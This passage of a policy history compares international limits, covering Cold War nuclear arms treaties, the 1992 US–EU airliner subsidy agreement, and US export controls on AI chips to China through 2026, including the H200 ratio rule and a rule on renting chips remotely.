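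As the Cold War ended, the allies shortened the list. In May 1990 the White House (1990) proposed "higher fences around fewer goods", and a year later CoCom, which had already cut the list by a third, agreed to halve what remained. The Soviet Union could not end CoCom by giving notice, the way Japan had ended the naval limits. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

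## US–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences

While CoCom withheld computers from the Soviet Union, the United States negotiated with Moscow over nuclear missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, together called SALT I, which the two governments signed on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The freeze largely held, but both countries put more warheads on each missile.

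### How the Soviet Union reached parity

In late 1966 the United States had about three times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Soviet Reactions to a US Decision to Deploy ABM Defenses* (1966). The United States then stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. The Soviet Union kept building, and went from about 1,000 ICBMs to about 1,500 during the arms limitation talks that began in November 1969, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

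More launchers would have added little to American security. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Defence Secretary McNamara (1967) said that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert already carried more than 2,200 weapons of about that size. Once the Soviet Union could do similar damage in return, neither side had much use for a larger arsenal. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that more nuclear power did not necessarily bring more "usable political strength".

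Nixon accepted parity reluctantly. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts that Nixon remembered a ten-to-one American advantage in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and wanted superiority back. But after years of war in Vietnam, Americans would not support a more expensive arms race. Moscow also had more reason to accept a freeze in 1972 than in 1966, when a freeze would have left it with a third as many ICBMs as the United States.

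### The case against missile defence

American strategy relied on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise attack. If both sides have this ability, neither can expect to gain by striking first. But if one side builds a defence that can stop most of the other's missiles, the other can no longer be sure of retaliating and has to build more missiles to restore the threat.

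McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, estimated in 1966 how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976:

| | No new American defence | Extra defence for 25 cities | Extra defence for 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the missile defence | none | $9.9 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Deaths if Moscow had not responded to the defence | 100 million | 15 million | 10 million |
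| Deaths if Moscow had added missiles | 100 million | 90 million | 75 million |

The estimates for a war started by the United States would have worried Moscow more. In those estimates, Soviet retaliation would kill 80 million Americans with no new defence, but only 5 million with the larger one. A defence works best against an opponent that has already lost many of its missiles, so building one can look like preparation for a first strike. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to plan its forces with a US first strike in mind.

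Earlier American studies had found that a defence would cost two to ten times as much as the missiles needed to overcome it, but a State Department analysis by Kitchen (1966) reported that the two costs now looked about equal. McNamara's case therefore depended on Moscow being willing to pay for the missiles even if they were not much cheaper than the defence. He thought this virtually certain.

The American military chiefs disagreed. At a meeting with President Johnson, recorded in the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966), General Earle Wheeler said nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, and a missile defence might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied it was "inconceivable" that Moscow would not respond. He forecast two decades of escalation that would leave neither side better off, but admitted it was hard to defend a policy that seemed to deny Americans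 protection. In September 1967 he announced a limited missile defence but still warned against a large one.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected the case for limiting defences, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. His country was already building a system around Moscow. Historians know less about why Soviet leaders changed their minds, but there were practical reasons. McNamara estimated that defending major Soviet cities would cost $20–25 billion, and the United States was already developing ways to overwhelm such a system. In the preamble to the 1972 treaty, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1972), both governments said that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons.

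### What the 1972 agreements limited

The ABM Treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against missiles. Each could protect its capital and one ICBM field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence. Early-warning radars had to be on each country's borders and face outwards. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

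The Interim Agreement set unequal limits on launchers. These figures come from the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reproduces the text with an official commentary:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

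A country could exceed its starting level of submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers, so the overall limits were 1,710 launchers for the United States and about 2,360, or 38 percent more, for the Soviet Union.

The United States accepted this because it led in bombers and in warheads per missile, and the agreement limited neither. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw "relative strategic parity" overall, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. He was weighing Soviet launchers against American warheads and bombers, so his judgement would hold only as long as the United States kept its advantages.

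Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's intelligence monitoring or deliberately hide what they were doing, and a joint commission discussed complaints. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to count, but the Soviet Union refused. The two sides also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation published its own definition. The delegation warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

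### More warheads on the same launchers

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. In 1966, American planners intended to use MIRVs to increase the number of warheads on their missiles from 1,446 to 4,060 by 1972, partly to get past Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty limited those defences, which removed much of this reason for adding warheads, but the United States kept adding them.

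The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974. By December 1987 it had 1,392 ICBMs and 968 submarine missiles, according to figures on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. These 2,360 launchers were almost exactly the number the 1972 agreement had allowed, but they carried 10,133 warheads, more than four each.

The Pentagon's count of Soviet strategic warheads rose from 5,000 at the start of 1979 to 7,000 two years later, while its count of American warheads stayed at about 9,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider these figures too low for both countries, partly because they included only some bomber weapons.

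MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 can destroy only 50 silos. If each missile carries six, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 34 missiles and keep 66 in reserve. In practice, submarines made an attack much riskier, because an attacker could not easily find them. Even so, SALT I had left each side's ability to retaliate exposed to MIRVs while protecting it from missile defences.

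### Did SALT I redirect the arms race?

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban MIRVs. He warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger argues that SALT I spurred the race. In his account, Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority, but misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own.

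In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of MIRVs. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2016), doubts that this was candid and says Kissinger and his colleagues knew warhead numbers would rise sharply. Kissinger later gave another explanation in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, saying that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up and that he had been reluctant to give them up during the Vietnam War.

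The American plans better support the view that SALT I merely recorded what governments had already decided. By 1966, three years before the talks began, the United States had chosen to stop adding launchers and to add warheads. Congress's reluctance to pay for a large missile defence also makes it hard to credit the ABM Treaty with preventing one. The agreement to freeze launchers probably affected Soviet choices more, since the Soviet Union was still adding ICBMs when it accepted the freeze. But it might have turned to MIRVs anyway, to match the Americans.

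A later agreement, SALT II, was meant to limit MIRVs. In 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed that each could put them on no more than 1,320 missiles, and in 1979 they signed a treaty with equal overall limits on missiles and bombers. The US Senate never approved it. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, judges that SALT II restrained the Soviet build-up only moderately. Some American intelligence projections were that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had only 6,846 at the end of 1987. This gap is weak evidence of how much the limits achieved, because the projections may have been too high.

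### Unequal cuts in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not limit similar missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. McGuire, a former American arms control official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that it was the first major arms control treaty to require intrusive inspections.

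McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted these terms because his country could no longer afford the arms race and because American advances in missile defence and precision weapons were weakening its position. McGuire considers this the exception to a pattern in which rivals accept such limits only at parity. But the bargain was less one-sided than the missile totals make it look. Gorbachev gave up more missiles, but some of the American missiles removed in return could hit Soviet territory from Western Europe, while the Soviet missiles mainly threatened American allies.

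The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 returned to equal limits and was the first to cap the number of warheads. It allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. A 1990 paper on the website of the Federation of American Scientists put the existing totals at 1,847 for the United States and 2,448 for the Soviet Union. By those figures, the United States had to cut its total by 13 percent and the Soviet Union by 35 percent.

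### How the limits ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty first. President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers and gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and within days work began on a missile-defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet missiles, could not stop the withdrawal.

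The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this. American officials also objected that China, which had never signed the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it wanted.

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of the treaties to expire. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits.

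In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials objected to the treaty because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that they also wanted to address China's growing arsenal. China had about 600 warheads and was adding roughly 100 a year, but it refused to negotiate and said the two larger powers should make cuts first.

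Russia said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But both countries can deploy more warheads without building more missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the United States if the Americans began expanding their force.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the United States had still not begun negotiating new limits with Russia or China.

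## The 1992 US–European agreement on aircraft subsidies

In July 1992 the United States and the European Community, soon to become the European Union (EU), agreed to limit government aid for developing and building large airliners, but not the number of airliners that Boeing or Europe's Airbus could sell. The agreement lasted twelve years, and another seventeen years of litigation and tariffs followed.

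### A market with room for two

American companies dominated the airliner market in the 1960s. Airbus began operating in December 1970 as a consortium of national companies, at first French and German, with money from their governments. The fullest account of the agreement's early years is GAO's *International Trade* (1994), for which congressional auditors interviewed officials and manufacturers on both sides.

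GAO cites an estimate that a manufacturer had to sell 600 aircraft of a new model to break even. The economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman concluded that the world market could support at most two makers of similar aircraft, and perhaps only one without government help. European governments therefore had reason to fear that Boeing would have a monopoly if they didn't support Airbus. Boeing feared a competitor that didn't have to make a profit.

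Each side had a study to support its claim that the other unfairly subsidized its aircraft industry. A 1990 report for the US Commerce Department put European governments' net support for Airbus at $13.1 billion and concluded that Airbus would not have been viable without it. A 1991 report for the Europeans estimated that American manufacturers had received $18–22 billion between 1976 and 1990 through military and space research and tax breaks.

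Washington could not easily drive Airbus out of the market. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, the other large American manufacturer, repeatedly opposed trade action because they feared losing sales to European airlines. American airlines liked Airbus's aggressive selling. In 1991 the United States brought a GATT complaint about Airbus subsidies, but suspended the case in exchange for new talks.

### Terms

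The 1992 agreement between the United States and the European Community covered aircraft with at least 100 seats. It banned new direct aid for producing them. Governments could still fund up to 33 percent of the cost of developing a new model, compared with about 75 percent for earlier Airbus models. They first had to show, on conservative assumptions, that they could reasonably expect to recover their money within 17 years.

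The agreement defined indirect support as government spending on aeronautics, including military aircraft, that brought an "identifiable benefit" to particular airliners. Annual benefits could not exceed 3 percent of the civil aircraft industry's turnover, or 4 percent of any one company's. Because American manufacturers sold much more, the 3 percent limit allowed them about $700 million in 1992 and the Europeans about $180 million.

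The agreement exempted aid that governments had already promised, though they could not make its terms more generous. American officials told GAO that the real bargain was that Europe would limit future aid and the United States would stop contesting past aid. European officials said they had accepted a limit on direct support in return for a limit on indirect support.

### The direct ceiling applied to the A380

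The A380, a double-deck airliner that Airbus originally called the A3XX, shows how the ceiling worked. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus expected to spend $12 billion on development and planned to get 30 percent of that from governments. The agreement split the permitted aid into two parts with different interest rates. The table is based on the assumption that the governments used the part with the lower rate first.

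| | Most the agreement allowed | Planned for the A3XX |
|---|---|---|
| At the government's own borrowing cost (first 25%) | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| At one percentage point more (next 8%) | $0.96 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Total | $3.96 billion | $3.60 billion |

The limit applied to estimated or actual cost, whichever was lower. If Airbus had developed the aircraft for $10 billion, the ceiling would have fallen to $3.3 billion. If costs had risen to $15 billion, it would have stayed at $3.96 billion.

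Airbus would repay the aid through a royalty on each aircraft delivered. If it forecast 500 deliveries, the royalties had to be set to bring in 20 percent of the planned repayments by the 200th aircraft and 70 percent by the 425th. If sales stopped at 250, the governments would have received only about a third of what they expected, and the agreement did not require Airbus to make up the difference. A bank would normally demand repayment however badly the aircraft sold. The aid was valuable to Airbus even at a reasonable interest rate because governments shared the risk of failure.

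### What counted as indirect support

The governments disagreed about indirect support at their first formal consultation, in March 1993. The Europeans counted American budgets for aeronautics research, including NASA programmes and a Pentagon project for a "national aerospace plane", and estimated American support in 1992 at 4.4 to 5.8 percent of turnover, well over the limit. In July the United States reported that its indirect support was zero.

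The US government estimated the benefit of the research it funded by asking Boeing and McDonnell Douglas how much that research had reduced the cost of their airliners, excluding publicly available results. Both companies said it had saved them nothing so far. The government argued that this was unsurprising, since only research done after July 1992 counted and research takes years to reduce costs.

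The European side objected that the companies had an interest in giving a low figure. It also wanted to count research that had failed, because knowing what doesn't work can save a company money. The Americans replied that no company would itself have paid for such research.

The wording favored the American approach because it limited identifiable benefits rather than budgets, but it gave no workable method for measuring those benefits. A Commerce Department official admitted that the negotiators had partly intended "to be vague". Some European manufacturers had also wanted vague wording because they hoped to receive more research money.

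### Weak checks and other routes for aid

Neither side could check much of what the other reported. Airbus's legal form exempted it from publishing its financial results. The Europeans listed their past loans but left out key terms, so the Americans could not tell whether governments later relaxed those terms. Deutsche Aerospace, Airbus's German partner, had suspended its repayments shortly before the signing. The Europeans could not fully assess the Pentagon's research budget, and the agreement let a government withhold information on security grounds.

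There was no arbitrator. The two sides had to consult, and if that failed, either could withdraw.

European aid also began to shift to forms the agreement did not restrict. The agreement excluded government purchases of company shares, provided that these did not "undermine" the other limits. In late 1992 Crédit Lyonnais, a majority state-owned bank, bought 20 percent of Aérospatiale, the French Airbus partner, for about $275 million. A year later French manufacturers asked for indirect support instead of direct aid, and in July 1994 Germany announced an $800 million aerospace research programme, with industry paying half.

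The ceiling on direct aid seems to have held. In a memo defending its side, the European Commission (2004) stated that governments had helped pay for only three of the eight Airbus models launched since 1990, and that the United States had not disputed that the loans kept to the agreement. But the limit was fairly easy to keep. A Deutsche Aerospace official told GAO that loans on the permitted terms were "not very interesting" to a company with good credit, although it might have asked for direct aid had there been no agreement.

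### Why the United States left

In 1994, governments concluded new subsidy rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which gave the United States a better alternative to the agreement. According to FlightGlobal, these rules were tougher than the 1992 limits, and the United States argued that aid to Airbus had to satisfy both. The Europeans were dissatisfied too. FlightGlobal reports that the EU asked to change the agreement in 1997, while examining Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, but the United States refused.

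In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Boeing was preparing a new model, the 7E7 (later the 787), and Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, warned that it did not want Europe to finance a competitor, according to FlightGlobal. The limits in the 1992 agreement had seemed useful when Airbus was the smaller rival, but they now permitted loans to the market leader.

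The United States withdrew from the agreement in October 2004 and filed a WTO case against European subsidies. The EU filed one against American subsidies. According to the US government's Office of Trade Agreements Negotiations and Compliance, the EU also argued that the withdrawal was invalid without a year's notice or evidence of a European breach. The agreement required twelve months' notice, but it also let a party leave if the other side was not complying.

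In its memo, the Commission accused the Americans of breaking the agreement first. It estimated indirect American support in 2003 at up to $2.74 billion, or 11.9 percent of turnover, nearly four times the limit. Eleven years after the first consultation, the two sides still had not agreed on how to test such a figure.

### Rulings and tariffs

Each side won part of its case at the WTO. The Appellate Body found in 2011 that European launch aid had unfairly harmed Boeing, and in 2012 that American support, including NASA and Pentagon research funding and state tax breaks, had unfairly harmed Airbus. The second ruling supported Europe's long-standing complaint that military and space research could act as a subsidy, but not its method of counting whole budgets as subsidies. Later reviews found that neither side had fully complied.

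In 2019 the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, and a year later European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods, according to Air Freight News. As with the American tariffs of 1987 over chips, the tariffs hit industries that were not part of the dispute. Importers of goods such as cheese, wine and tobacco had paid more than $3.3 billion in duties by the time the two sides agreed a truce (Rappler, 2021).

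### The truce of 2021 and the loan of 2026

On 15 June 2021 both sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years. According to EUbusiness's summary, they also promised to finance their manufacturers on market terms, to fund research openly, and to avoid research or tax support that harmed the other side. These promises replaced the old percentages. A market interest rate is in principle a stricter standard than a government's borrowing cost, but someone has to judge what the market would have charged.

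The truce outlasted its five-year term, which ended in July 2026. The EU extended its tariff suspension from 11 July and kept it under review, noting that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs (Gafta's *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*). Air Freight News described the extension as indefinite. On 9 July, President Trump separately accepted a finding that imports of aircraft, engines and parts threatened American national security. According to Thomson Reuters, he imposed no tariffs but gave his officials 180 days to report on negotiations.

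By then a new dispute had begun. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion ($3.4 billion) loan to Airbus for civil and military research, the largest corporate loan in its history. Boeing asked the US government to demand a "full accounting" of the terms. The bank called it "a normal loan, carrying interest" (The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*).

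On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that he had still received no details of the loan. The EU replied that the money was for broad research and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program", according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). The Americans used much the same argument in 1993 to defend NASA and Pentagon contracts. The loan may well be on market terms, but Washington cannot judge that without seeing the terms. Neither side had reimposed tariffs by late October, though Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* that the dispute could also endanger the wider US–EU trade deal.

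### Did the agreement preserve two makers?

Boeing and Airbus both survived, but the agreement probably contributed little to their survival. The 1990 American study had already found that Airbus was unlikely to need more aid for its existing models. By the time its sponsors accepted a limit on aid, Airbus no longer needed rescue. McDonnell Douglas disappeared while the agreement was in force.

The agreement cut the permitted share of direct aid by more than half and kept the dispute out of court for twelve years, which made it worthwhile even though the dispute later resumed. The renewed dispute was bearable because, although each side could lose sales and jobs, neither had to fear that the other would use a lead in airliners to dictate terms. Their industries also depended on each other. By the Commission's figures, Airbus was buying $5.6 billion of goods a year from American suppliers.

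The 1992 agreement committed both sides to seek similar limits for other countries. GAO already listed China among the potential entrants, along with Russia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Canada and Japan rejected the approach, and GAO thought other countries saw nothing to gain from it. The attempt failed, so the limits did not apply to newcomers. The same was true in memory chips, where Korean companies entered the market while Japan restrained its exports.

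The C919, an airliner made by the Chinese state-owned manufacturer COMAC, entered commercial service in 2023 and competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. Its development gave the older rivals a reason to settle. When Biden (2021) announced the truce in *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr*, he stressed that the United States and the EU would work together against Chinese practices that gave China's companies an unfair advantage.

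The same competition also encourages more aid. DW reported that the 2026 loan came as the EU tried to strengthen its industry against American and Chinese competitors. A strict new limit on aid to Boeing and Airbus alone could put both at a disadvantage against COMAC, whose government has accepted no such limit.

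## The United States and China since 2022: chip limits and AI talks

The United States and Europe both signed the aircraft agreement they later quarrelled over, but Washington imposed its limits on AI chips for China unilaterally and has changed them nearly every year since 2022. China has responded with its own restrictions, including on American chips that Washington is willing to let it buy. The two governments have also begun to discuss AI, but the results they have published don't limit how many chips either country may own or how capable a model either may build.

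### The largest lead possible

Until 2022, Chinese internet companies could buy the best AI chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. According to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the United States at the time refused exports meant for military use and exports that would make it lose its advantage in commercial technology with military applications.

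In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, changed the US aim from staying a couple of generations ahead to keeping the largest possible lead. He said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. Chinese officials therefore had reason to expect restrictions that went beyond weapons technology.

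Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* interpreted the restrictions as an attempt to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" China's development.

The first chip rule required a licence only if a chip reached two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its banned A100 but had a slower data link. It did the same with a newer chip, the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train a model that came close to the best American ones.

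In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-link test, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly than the banned chips but had very fast memory. Fast memory matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Nvidia's engineers made the best product the rules allowed, as naval architects had done when they designed "treaty cruisers" up to the 10,000-ton limit.

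### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide. Close allies could buy freely. Most other countries could each import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

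After industry and American partners protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then promised in July to grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and were discouraging purchases.

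### The H200 rule was a ratio limit

After meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the terms. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had previously presumed it would deny licences for such sales, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip fell below two ceilings.

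One ceiling limits "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The other limits how fast the chip can read its memory. The chip figures below are approximate and come from the makers' specifications.

| | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
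| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Ceiling in the January 2026 rule** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The ceiling is just above AMD's MI325X and well below the B200, part of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. China could therefore apply for chips more than six times as powerful as the H20 by this measure, but not for the ones American companies most wanted. In practice, the United States had gone back to selling China chips a generation or so behind the best.

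The rule also required an exporter to show that, for each chip model, the total TPP sent to China and Macau would be no more than 50 percent of the total it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States since that model's launch. If American customers had received one million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000.

This is a ratio limit of one to two, but it restrains China's total computing power much less precisely than the naval treaties restrained Japan's battleships. It applies to each chip model separately, and American customers also buy models that China cannot buy. If they added one million B200s to their one million H200s, the 500,000 Chinese H200s would provide only about 15 percent as much computing power as the American chips. The ratio also excludes chips that China makes, smuggles or rents. China had not agreed to the chip limit, whereas Japan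 had signed a treaty accepting its ratio.

The bureau's stated purposes also differ from Sullivan's. The rule refers to maintaining American "technological superiority", but its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A government could meet the second aim with a very small lead.

Washington also took a share of the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covered only exports from the United States and required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The chips therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and a presidential proclamation imposed a 25 percent duty on such imports (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026).

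### Should the United States sell second-rank chips?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that customers who rely on American chips will not build up a Chinese rival. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025, saying he wanted China to buy enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued for the H200 rule by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

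CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarises the economic argument that critics of export controls made in 2022. Chinese chip designers had too few customers because their products were worse than Nvidia's, and they could not improve their products without more customers. A ban on Nvidia's chips would give them those customers.

Opponents think China gains more from the chips than the United States gains from China's dependence on them. When Trump announced the H200 sales, Senator Elizabeth Warren said they risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, compared the policy in January 2026 to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Huang and Amodei both had a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies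 that would use the chips.

The opponents also answer the economic argument. Since October 2022, the United States and its allies have restricted chip-making equipment as well as chips, so Chinese designers may be unable to get enough chips made to meet demand. In that case, American sales would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Chinese companies, which would already be selling all they could make.

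Neither side of this debate had given enough weight to the possibility that the Chinese government would refuse to buy. On the day the bureau released the H200 rule, Bloomberg Law reported in a headline that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, believed China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). A policy of creating dependence works only if the customer expects the supply to last. Washington had cut off the A100, A800, H800 and H20 within three years, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that the supply would last.

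### Beijing restricts the H200

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to be shipped to the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

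Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the decision. The decision came a day after the US government filed new chip restrictions and a week after Huang's resignation, so Beijing's reluctance may not be the only cause.

China is limiting its own access to computing power while its companies want more of it. Its government evidently considers a domestic chip industry worth the delay. Chinese commentators see a similar benefit in American restrictions, which they expect to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times (2026)). Japanese companies in the 1980s did not need a policy of self-sufficiency because they already led in the product Washington wanted to limit.

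### Rare earths

China can also retaliate in a way that Japan could not in 1986. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and supplies to American and other foreign manufacturers soon fell.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some goods made outside China that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States had long applied its chip controls to goods made in other countries, and China was now claiming a similar power.

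Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. They agreed to a one-year tariff truce and a suspension of China's new rare earth controls, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The United States in turn suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

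Rare earths were still in dispute in September 2026, when the White House said the two countries were working to return shipments to "appropriate levels" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The truce does not restrict the use of AI chips or rare earths for military purposes. It holds because each country can interrupt something the other needs, but both are trying to reduce their dependence.

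### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained banned chips through smugglers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who study AI policy, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. A company could train a leading model with 140,000 of these chips if it could get and connect them all, but smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers.

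Renting chips abroad was easier, and for years it was usually legal. A Chinese company could, for example, pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its work on Nvidia chips that never entered China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later.

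Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H200s, so the 10,000 chips that some Chinese companies received legally would be about 13 times the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster.

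The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. Data centres in these countries could lose customers even though the countries are not the target, much as the 1986 agreement hurt European chip buyers.
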